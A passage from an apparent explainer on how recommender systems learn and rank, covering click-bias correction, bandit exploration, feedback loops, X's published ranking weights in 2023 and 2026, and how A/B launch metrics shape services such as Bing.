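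One remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. With a minimum of 0.1, each of the six clicks would count as ten and the standard error would fall to about 0.024, but the estimate would be 0.06, far too low. Clipping still improved results in the simulations when there were few clicks. In those cases, the fully corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. Joachims and colleagues also found that overestimating small propensities did little damage, but underestimating them could be harmful.

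### What a corrected click rate measures

The corrected rates can be used to predict how many clicks another ranking would get. With A on top, the two videos together get 280 clicks per thousand showings. With B on top, B would get 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 240 and A would get 80, a total of 320. The correction helps find the order that brings more clicks, but B's corrected rate could be high because a misleading title attracts people.

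*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies "tolerance", in which someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises it is not what they wanted and carries on for a while anyway. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. Ordinary logs record it as a click and some viewing time.

On a video-sharing platform with millions of users, Zou and colleagues identified likely cases from behaviour such as shallow viewing and changed their training labels so that they no longer counted as full evidence of interest. In live tests, the best of several deployments raised the share of users who returned the next day by 0.67 per cent. Returning the next day is only a proxy for having been glad of the visit, but the result suggests that some of the error in click data comes from treating every click as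 full evidence of interest, which adjusting for position cannot fix.

### Video length and watch time

Watch time is also biased towards longer videos. Zhan, Pei and colleagues examined more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) and found that people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, the app also began showing more long videos and fewer short ones, which they attribute to the platform's aim of increasing watch time. YouTube's weighted logistic regression can make this bias worse, because long videos tend to get the largest weights and so dominate training.

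Zhan and colleagues distinguish two effects of video length. People spend more time on longer videos, and a model of watch time should predict that. Length also influences which videos the system shows, and so which examples the next model learns from. The researchers want to remove the second effect and keep the first.

Their method sorts the training examples by video length into groups of equal size. Within each group, it replaces the seconds watched with a quantile, the share of views in the group that were no longer than this one. Suppose one user watches 18 seconds of a 20-second video and another watches 60 seconds of a five-minute video. In raw seconds, the second view scores more than three times as high. But if the first view is at least as long as 80 per cent of the views in its group, and the second at least as long as only 40 per cent in its own, their labels become 0.8 and 0.4.

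A single model learns to predict these quantiles for all groups. Using more groups removes more of the bias but leaves fewer examples in each. In offline tests, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of groups grew. Kuaishou adopted the method after live experiments. Zhan and colleagues report that in those experiments it made watch-time predictions more accurate and increased video consumption.

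When serving users, however, the system converts the predicted quantile back into seconds, using the distribution for videos of that length. In the example, the predictions would again be 18 and 60 seconds. The model has learned more evenly from short and long videos, but a service that ranks by predicted seconds will still put the five-minute video first. To stop favouring length, it would have to rank by something else, such as the quantile. *DADF* (2026) proposes another training framework for removing bias from watch-time predictions.

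### Exploration

Reweighting cannot help with an item that users never saw, because its propensity is zero and there are no clicks to divide. The service has to show the item to someone to learn whether users would click it. Statisticians study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. For a news site, each article is a machine and a click is a payout of 1.

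The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε the system shows a random article, and the rest of the time it shows the one with the highest estimated click rate. If ε is 0.1, one page view in ten goes to exploration. The random choice is as likely to be an article that users have already ignored a thousand times as one that was added a minute ago.

Upper-confidence-bound methods direct exploration towards uncertainty by adding a bonus to the estimate for each article, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed a version called LinUCB that takes account of the user. It describes the user by a list of features x, fits weights θ for each article, and shows the article with the highest value of

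θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first part is the predicted click rate. In the second, A is a table that summarises the users who have already seen the article, and the square root is large when few of them resembled the current user. Engineers choose α, which sets how much weight uncertainty gets.

With one feature that always equals 1, the bonus is α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the system has shown the article. If α is 0.5, an article with 10 clicks in 99 showings has an estimate of 0.10 and a bonus of 0.05, for a total of 0.15. A new article with no clicks in three showings has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 0.25, so the system shows it next. If it still has no clicks after eleven showings, its bonus falls to 0.144 and the system shows the older article instead.

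Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logged data from a featured-news panel on Yahoo's front page. The log had about 36 million records of articles shown at random to some users during a week in May 2009. The researchers went through it in order, checked which article LinUCB would have chosen, and kept a record only when that was the article Yahoo had shown. With 20 articles, this keeps about one record in 20. Because the original choices were random, the remaining records give an unbiased estimate of the click rate LinUCB would have had, provided that one visit does not influence the next.

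The test split traffic into a part for exploring and a part that always received the article with the highest current estimate of click rate. In the second part, LinUCB's click rate was 12.5 per cent higher than that of an epsilon-greedy method that ignored user features. Most of this gain came from personalisation, since epsilon-greedy with the same features was 10.8 per cent higher. The method of exploring made a large difference in the exploration traffic, where LinUCB's click rate was 24.2 per cent higher than that of epsilon-greedy without features, while epsilon-greedy with features did slightly worse than the version without them.

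Thompson sampling explores by drawing random numbers. For each item, it keeps a probability distribution over possible click rates, called Beta(a, b). This usually starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each click adds 1 to a, and each showing without a click adds 1 to b. To fill a page, the system draws one click rate from each item's distribution and shows the items with the highest draws. A new item has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for the system to show it.

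On a large service, a new item can get far too many chances. If the best existing thumbnail for a game has a click rate of 3 per cent, a new one that starts at Beta(1, 1) will beat it in 97 per cent of draws. After 22 showings without a click, the new one will still beat it in about half. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) addresses this problem at the games platform Roblox. The method calculates a starting distribution that gives a new item a chosen probability, say one in ten, of beating the current best. It was tested in an online experiment on a system that selects thumbnails for millions of users, where it gave engineers precise control over the amount of exploration and made the system more efficient.

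All of these methods aim to maximise total clicks over time, or another reward that engineers choose. Here, regret means the number of clicks lost by not always choosing the best item. LinUCB fits its weights by reducing prediction error, as an ordinary click model does, but it chooses articles to maximise total clicks. It shows articles with uncertain click rates because the resulting data may lead to more clicks later, and it does not otherwise favour variety.

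### Retraining on the system's own output

Without correction or exploration, an early advantage can last indefinitely. Suppose two videos are equally attractive, with r = 0.20, but one starts in place 1. With the examination rates used above, it gets 160 clicks per thousand showings and the other gets 80. A model trained on raw click rates keeps the first video on top, where it again gets more clicks, which seems to confirm the ranking. This is an example of performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data later used to judge it.

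In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop for 100 users whose preferences never changed. Ten new items arrived at each step, and each user chose one item based on its place in the list and the user's own taste. They compared four common kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that was given how much each user would enjoy every item. In one version they trained the recommenders once, and in another they retrained them at every step on all the data so far.

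Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two people who each chose ten items, five of them shared, score 5/15, or 0.33. After a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then the difference faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing under every system except the random one, without a matching increase in users' enjoyment of their choices. Ranking by popularity made the population as a whole most alike. Users who got less enjoyment than they would have from the ideal recommender tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

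The loop also distorts evaluation, because a log collected under one recommender contains mostly the items it favoured. An offline test on that log gives an advantage to new systems that resemble that recommender. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could make users both less alike and better off.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) ran a simulation in which each response to an item also shifted the user's interest in it. A system showed one user five items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. Under every method except random choice, the set of items shown quickly narrowed to five. This happened even with Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which explore to find what gets clicks but explore less once they have found it.

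Combining continued exploration with a steady supply of new items helped. The upper-confidence-bound method, which had to show every new item at least once, almost entirely prevented interests from running to extremes, even when the stock grew at a slowing rate. Thompson sampling needed the stock to keep growing at a constant rate. Jiang and colleagues assumed that recommendations shift interests, so their simulation is not evidence that real recommendations change people. It does show that adding exploration does not guarantee lasting variety.

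### Popularity rankings with real participants

Simulated users do what their programmers assume. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports two controlled experiments with real people in the United States. Each list they saw contained ten news articles about the same event, two from each of five political positions ranging from extreme left to extreme right. Participants clicked on one article, read it, and said whether they would like or share it on social media. The topics were gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

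In the first experiment, 432 people saw lists in a fixed random order, so the researchers could measure position bias without a feedback loop. Moving an article up one place made a click about 1.09 times as likely. Over nine places this compounds to about 2.2 times, a much weaker effect than in the example with A and B. People also preferred articles that matched their own views. About half the time, those at the extremes said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent of the time for moderates and people in the centre.

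In the second experiment, clicks by 1,534 people reordered the lists shown to later participants. There were 24 rankings, three for each topic under each of two rules, with about 253 choices in each. Under the neutral rule, everyone saw the same list and each click gave an article one point. Under the other rule, there were separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants. A click alone still added one point, but a click followed by a like or share added 101.

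Under the neutral rule, centrist articles rose to an average place of 2.4. Under the rule that rewarded engagement and personalised the lists, they fell to 3.9 for left-leaning participants and 5.5 for right-leaning ones. Extreme-right articles rose from an average place of 7.7 to 3.2 for right-leaning participants, and extreme-left articles rose from 6.0 to 4.1 for left-leaning participants. Both groups clicked about 20 per cent more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. The choices of centrist participants did not change significantly.

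The neutral ranking also had a popularity loop, but it favoured the centre, so such a loop does not have to favour extreme content. The second rule favoured the extremes because people there liked and shared more, and the rule gave those actions a hundred extra points.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement together, so it cannot separate their effects. In simulations based on the first experiment, both mattered, but personalisation had the stronger effect on how far apart the two sides' choices were. The statistical tests are also less reliable than the number of participants suggests, because clicks in the same ranking influence one another. Three rankings for each combination of topic and rule are too few to test whole rankings against each other, though the results held when D'Ignazi and colleagues grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The researchers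 measured what people clicked and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Users who know the system is learning

All the corrections above treat a user's response to an item as a fact about the user and the item. But people who know that a service learns from their clicks may click differently. Someone might click "like" on a song only to get more from the same singer, or skip a favourite for fear that the service will then play too little else.

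*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 750 people and a custom-built music player. Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half knew only that the researchers wanted to learn about musical preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would. For a second session, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned. The choice of songs did not actually depend on what participants did.

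People who read that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people who read that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not, on almost every measure. Since these two groups read the same descriptions, this difference makes it less likely that participants were merely doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some kept several accounts for different moods or used a private browsing window for things they did not want the algorithm to learn from.

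Inverse-propensity weighting cannot correct for this because it assumes that r, the chance of a click after examination, stays the same when the ranking changes. If users choose their clicks partly to influence future pages, r depends on how they believe the algorithm works. A new algorithm, or a news story about the old one, can then change r even if users' tastes stay the same.

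## The ranking score: how predictions become an order

Separate predictions for likes, replies and other actions do not settle which post goes first, because one post may be more likely to get a like and another more likely to get a reply. Most services settle it with a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is that action's weight. Actions the service wants have positive weights, and actions such as blocking the author have negative ones. If the model predicts a quantity, such as seconds of viewing, the formula uses the expected quantity instead of a probability.

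Suppose post A is a photograph of a finished loaf, and post B is a question about whether supermarket bread is really bread. The model predicts that a particular user has a 0.10 chance of liking A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For B, it predicts a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A goes first.

In 2023, Twitter (now X) published weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. With these weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185 and B scores 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.69. B now ranks first, although the model's parameters and training loss have not changed.

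A leads by 0.07 on likes and B leads by 0.04 on replies, so B ranks first whenever the weight on replies is more than 0.07/0.04 = 1.75 times the weight on likes. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling every weight would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

Twitter revised its 2023 weights soon after publishing them, so they are easy to misquote. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes the former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen on the first version, in which a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, making a reply worth 54 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights, including 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. The first version also gave 75 points to a reply that the post's author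 then responded to, so the formula strongly favoured posts likely to start a conversation, whether friendly or not.

### X's code of January and May 2026

X replaced that system and published code for the new one on 20 January 2026. Ten days earlier, its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to release code again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The next update described in X's notes is dated 15 May.

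The code builds the "For You" feed, which X shows by default. One component, Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, uses embeddings to search for posts from everyone else.

A second part of Phoenix then makes the predictions for posts from both sources. It is a transformer, a neural network that learns how much each item in a sequence should affect its calculations about the others. X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, it works from the last 128 posts the user engaged with. X's notes list fifteen predicted actions, including likes, replies, reposts, clicks, shares, dwelling on a post and following its author. Four of the fifteen are negative, namely pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

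After computing the weighted sum, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

X claims to have removed every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics (rules of thumb) from the system, but that describes how the model judges a post's relevance. People still have to decide how much a predicted reply is worth compared with a predicted like, and neither release gave the numbers. Someone with the January code and the exact predictions for A and B could not have worked out which would rank first.

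Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calling the January code "redacted". Wiedemann also considered it less transparent than it might first appear in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. The May release added a small trained version of Phoenix, with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, so anyone could run the whole process from retrieval to ranking. It did not include the model that ranks posts for X's users.

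### The weights of August 2026

X published numerical weights on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, lists the main ones. The right-hand column below shows the probability each action needs to change the score by 0.05, the amount that a 10 per cent chance of a like adds.

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability that moves the score by 0.05 |
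|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Repost | 1 | 5% |
| Follow the author | 4 | 1.25% |
| Reply, quote or send by direct message | 5 | 1% |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 | 0.25% |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.16% |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12% |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.09% |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.02% |

A reply now counts as much as ten likes, down from 27. With these weights, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.265, so B still ranks first, but the ratio between their scores is smaller than in 2023.

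The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it has received. Soon after the release, people began to claim, wrongly, that one report cancels 468 likes (234/0.5 = 468), and X added an explanation to the code the next day. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If the average chance of a like were 3 per cent, the average chance of a report would be below 0.003 per cent. Likes would then add 0.015 to a typical score, and reports would subtract less than about 0.007.

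The penalty matters when the model predicts that a viewer may object. If it predicted a 0.1 per cent chance that the user would report B, the penalty would subtract 0.234 from B's score and leave it at 0.031, well below A. A user with a lower predicted chance of reporting would still see B first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, points out that a wave of coordinated reports could still affect a post in other ways, such as through the training data or the moderation systems.

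### What a weight can and cannot reveal

The weights in the table depend on what X values, but they also compensate for how rare an action is. If replies are ten times rarer than likes, they need ten times the weight to contribute as much on average. X therefore doesn't necessarily value copied links most, even though they are at the top of the table. Similarly, muting has a larger penalty than blocking, but X may not consider it a worse verdict on a post.

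An action also affects the order only if its predicted probability differs between candidates. If every post had a 1 per cent chance of a reply, raising the reply weight from 5 to 500 would add 4.95 to every score and leave the order unchanged. The weight affects the order most for users and topics where some posts are much more likely than others to get replies.

Errors in the predictions can affect the order in the same way as changes in the weights. If a model predicts twice the true probability of a reply for every post, the posts are ranked as if the reply weight had doubled from 5 to 10. Calibration therefore matters for feeds as well as for ad auctions.

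The August release contained far more than the earlier ones, but outsiders still cannot compute a real feed from it. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to make them harder to evade. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, X also left out the live model's trained parameters and the advertising auction. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X says outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the release. That is a useful check that the code works, but a model trained on different data will make different predictions.

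The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* made the same point about the 2023 release. Two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. Anyone can use the published weights to work out how A and B would rank for a given set of predictions, as above, but only X knows the actual predictions. Some of X's settings also differ between experimental groups, so a number in the public file may not apply to every user.

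### Facebook, TikTok and advertising

Facebook adopted one of the best-known sets of weights in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, reported the point values from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. A furious comment could count as much as a kind one. Multipliers depended on how close the people were.

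*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook later changed the value of emoji reactions. An angry reaction had counted for five likes since 2017, and the company lowered this to four in 2018 and to one and a half early in 2020. Its data scientists had found in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. In September 2020 Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each. With a weight of zero, a predicted angry reaction adds nothing to a post's score, however accurate the prediction, but the comments that angry people write can still raise it.

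TikTok's formula became public through an internal document that Smith (2021) described in the New York Times in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Here V is the weight and E(playtime) is the expected viewing time. According to the document, this is a simplified version of a more complicated equation that followed the same logic. The article gave no values for the weights, so nobody can tell from it whether TikTok ranked mostly by viewing time. If V(playtime) were 0.01 and V(like) were 1, ten more seconds of expected viewing would count as much as a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a like. If V(playtime) were 0.001, those ten seconds would count only as much as a 1-point rise.

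When an auction ranks ads by bid times predicted click rate, the bid takes the place of the action weight. The advertiser sets the bid in money, so the score is the revenue the service can expect from showing the ad once, if the advertiser pays what it bids. Likes and replies have no such unit, so a company has to decide for itself how many likes a reply is worth. Companies commonly adjust these weights through live experiments, which require some other measure of success.

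### Adjustments after the sum

A post's position depends on more than the weighted sum. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several further steps in the August code, and they can matter as much as the weights.

If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the post's score into a narrow band just above zero. Posts with negative totals therefore rank below every post with a positive total but keep their order among themselves. X also uses a form of exploration to give new authors a chance. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

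The author-diversity step reduces the score of each additional post by the same person. The published multipliers follow

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of that author's posts already counted. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third about 44 per cent, and none falls below 25 per cent. Say a baker has three posts with scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, and another author has one with 0.20. Without the adjustment, the baker fills the first three places. With it, the baker's posts score 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, and the other author's post moves up to second.

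X also multiplies the scores of all posts by 0.75, except original posts (not replies or reposts) from accounts the user follows. After ranking, a visibility check removes some posts, so X selects 50 in order to show 35. A separate program then inserts the advertisements and can move ordinary posts out of score order so that suitable posts appear next to each ad.

### The boost for friends' posts

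X changed its ranking several times in 2026. On 13 July Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced "a small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals (accounts that follow each other). Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him as saying that the system had lacked information about mutuals, and that replies had come to feel like a battleground with strangers.

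The August code shows a way of doing this, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces in detail. When an original post comes from a mutual, X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 and leaves the other weights unchanged. This raises the scores of mutuals' posts most when the user is likely to reply, and very little when the user would only read them.

Suppose post A, the photograph of the loaf, comes from a mutual, and post B comes from a stranger. The discount for strangers reduces B from 0.265 to 0.199, which is still higher than A's 0.10. With the boost, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25 and goes first, with four fifths of its score coming from a 1 per cent chance of a reply.

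According to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*, X began its test on a Friday and released the change to everyone late the following Monday. Bier reported a 3.15 per cent rise in replies, a 1.8 per cent rise in original posts and a 1.19 per cent rise in the reach of small accounts. Later that week he wrote that users were sending double the average number of posts and replies. The two claims are hard to reconcile if both describe the effect of the boost. The reported doubling could also reflect excitement about the change, as users posted to see whether their friends were back.

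No one outside X has confirmed these figures. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that X had not disclosed the strength of the boost or how it would measure success, and that the May code already contained data on mutual follows. The August release included the strength of the boost, but we can't tell from it whether the July test used the same number. One would expect a higher reply weight to increase replies, so an increase is weak evidence that people found the conversations more pleasant.

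### Changes in the autumn

In October, Musk announced a ranking model that should better predict how long a user will spend viewing a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. The August code already included viewing time in the score, with a weight of 0.004 for each predicted second. The yes-or-no prediction of whether the user would dwell at all had a weight of zero.

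A better prediction can change the order even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the model's estimate of viewing time enters the formula in seconds, and the model expects the user to look at B for 5 seconds. B's score rises from 0.265 to 0.285. If the old model expects the user to look at A for 40 seconds, A scores 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 and comes second. If the new model expects 50 seconds, A scores 0.30 and comes first. The real model may rescale its output before X applies the weight, so this example shows how the order can change, but not how large the effect is.

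The retrieval model selects candidates before ranking, and a post that isn't a candidate gets no ranking score. A retrieval model that selects posts people finish might include a long explanation that would otherwise be missed, but it might equally include a one-line joke, since nearly everyone finishes those.

Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that X has not disclosed how heavily it weights the new models relative to likes and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* adds that the announcement does not establish whether X had released them to all users. Musk shared a chart of the total seconds users spend on X and described the growth as exponential. Nobody has independently verified the figures, and the chart cannot separate the new models' effect from that of other changes.

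X kept adjusting its weights through the autumn, if one user's reading is correct. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from December 2026, Mick goes through the latest release with the help of the AI model Claude. He reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew in steps from 43.2 in August to 55.72, while the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. At equal probability, one "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December. The penalty had therefore become slightly smaller relative to a like, though it had grown relative to a mute or a report, whose weights had not changed.

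Mick also describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. The description of the reply label in X's code reads: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Such labels address a weakness of any published or guessable formula. If replies are worth ten likes, authors have a reason to end every post with a question. The model will correctly predict that people answer, but the weight will reward something X did not want. Mick says he could not confirm that X already applies the labels in the score, because a switch that would show this is missing from the public code.

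### Scoring one post at a time

The ranking score would not measure the quality of the whole feed even if the predictions were perfect and the weights well chosen. By design, Phoenix makes its predictions for each post using that post and the user's history, but not the other candidates. Sorting by such scores gives the best page only if each post is worth the same whatever surrounds it and the value of the page is the sum of the values of its posts.

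That condition often fails. Suppose the page has room for two posts, and the service wants as many likes as possible. Posts C and D report the same football result, and post E is about bread. The model correctly predicts the chance of a like for each post on its own, which is 0.10 for C, 0.10 for D and 0.07 for E. Sorting selects C and D, with an apparent total of 0.20 expected likes. But someone who has just read the result in C has less reason to like it again in D. If the chance for D falls to 0.03 after C, the expected total is 0.13, while C and E would have brought 0.17.

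Comparing whole pages would solve this in principle, but there are too many of them. The short-video service mentioned at the beginning chooses six videos from 120 candidates, which allows about 2.6 trillion ordered pages. X chooses 35 posts from a few thousand. Scoring candidates separately takes only one evaluation per candidate, and the scores remain valid when the set of candidates changes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so when a user refreshes the feed, it can build the next page from them without running the model again.

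Services therefore tend to score posts separately and repair the page afterwards. The author-diversity multipliers are a simple repair, which would not help in the football example if C and D had different authors. For that, X has a step that uses a determinantal point process, a mathematical method that favours sets of items which score highly and differ from one another. In its standard form, the value of a pair with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is

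q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

If C and D both have a quality of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the pair scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If E has a quality of 0.7 and a similarity to C of 0.1, C and E score 0.49 × 0.99, or about 0.49, so the method selects them over C and D. X's version has a setting between 0 and 1 for the balance between score and variety, which was 0.65 in August. The method avoids near-duplicates, but it uses similarity as a stand-in for how one post changes the user's interest in another, which the system does not measure here. A penalty on similarity would also tend to separate posts on the same subject that may be better together, such as a claim and its correction.

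A post can also affect what a user does after leaving the page. B may get a reply tonight but make the user less likely to open the app tomorrow, and a weighted sum of immediate actions has no term for that. YouTube's ranking network partly accounts for such effects by predicting satisfaction over the pages that follow a click. A service with an ordinary weighted sum can only choose weights that happen to favour posts with good later effects, and it has to find them by trying different weights on users and waiting to see the later effects.

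## The launch metric: what experiments on users select for

Engineers run a new set of action weights alongside the old set and compare the results to learn how the change affects later visits. They test new models, page designs and notification rules in the same way. The measure that decides these tests therefore influences the whole service, including the parts that gradient descent never adjusts.

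### How a launch experiment works

Suppose an engineer at a service like X proposes raising the weight on replies from 5 to 6. In the A/B test, a control group keeps the old weight and a treatment group gets the new one. Most online experiments randomly assign users by an ID stored in a browser cookie, according to Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010). If the groups' average number of visits then differs by too much to be due to chance, the weight is probably the cause, because the assignment was random.

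With a million users in each group, an average of 10 visits and a standard deviation of 15, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 0.04 visits, or 0.4 per cent of the average. Such a test would usually detect an effect of 0.5 per cent but miss one of 0.1 per cent.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft runs these tests. It calls the launch metric the "overall evaluation criterion" and lists "fitness function" as a synonym. With a retention guardrail, the new reply weight would have to raise replies per user without lowering the share of users who return the following week.

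Most experiments are short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities put the typical length at three days to three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Microsoft treats a week as the minimum, because people behave differently on different days of the week.

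The first few days of a test can be misleading. Even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67 per cent chance of falling outside the 95 per cent range that applies at the end of a three-week test. As data accumulate, the result drifts back towards zero, and the people who built the feature may think that users are getting used to it. Running a test for longer does not always make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for visits per user hardly shrank over 31 days because differences between users kept growing, so a more precise result required more users.

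### Keeping and dropping as a form of optimisation

According to Sigerson and colleagues, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and 100,000 experiments a year, and some run more. After each experiment, the company keeps or drops the change it tested. Over the years, the service comes to consist largely of changes that raised the launch metric.

This is an optimisation process, but unlike gradient descent, it needs no formula for the slope. It can therefore act on anything engineers can change, including action weights, the labels a model learns from, the training loss or the colour of a button. It is closer to selective breeding, since the people who propose changes often cannot tell which will succeed. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi and colleagues also quote an estimate that about 10 per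 cent of Google's 12,000 or so experiments in 2009 led to changes in the business.

If a company tests 1,000 changes in a year and keeps 100 that each raise time spent by 0.1 per cent, total time spent rises by about 10.5 per cent (1.001¹⁰⁰ = 1.105). This can happen without any of the engineers intending to make people spend more time on the product. If the company had judged the same 1,000 changes by how many users came back the next month, it would have kept a different set.

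The process also keeps some changes that only appear to work. Of 10,000 changes with no effect, about 250 will look like significant gains at the usual 95 per cent level. Microsoft once added code that slightly slowed the page after each click on a search result, and recorded clicks went up because the delay gave some browsers time to send a record of the click before leaving the page. Without the delay, those records were often lost. Users were not clicking more, so a company that launched whatever raised recorded clicks would have kept a slower page with no benefit to users.

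Managers can overrule an experiment's result. The workshop participants agreed that experimental estimates are one of several inputs to a launch decision, so this process optimises the launch metric only to the extent that managers follow the estimates.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in one experiment caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Two of Bing's main long-term goals at the time were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug greatly improved measures close to these goals.

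Kohavi and colleagues explain that people who got bad results had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which now looked better than the results around them. To find a more suitable metric, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose users average 10 sessions a month and 2 queries per session, or 20 queries a month. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the monthly total rises 10 per cent to 22. If the users then lose patience and have only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6, 12 per cent below the original 20. A short test would probably show the increase and miss the decline.

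The number of users can't show which version in an experiment is better, because the assignment fixes it. Queries per session may rise because people are struggling, or fall because they found the answer quickly or gave up. Sessions per user should rise if satisfied people come back more often, so Bing made this a key component of its launch metric. It still wanted to increase revenue, but without losing sessions.

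Some evidence supports the assumption that satisfied people return. In a later experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into rewording their queries, then gradually came back less often. Sessions are still an imperfect measure, since someone who fails to find an answer before lunch and tries again afterwards generates two sessions. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify a task.

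### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

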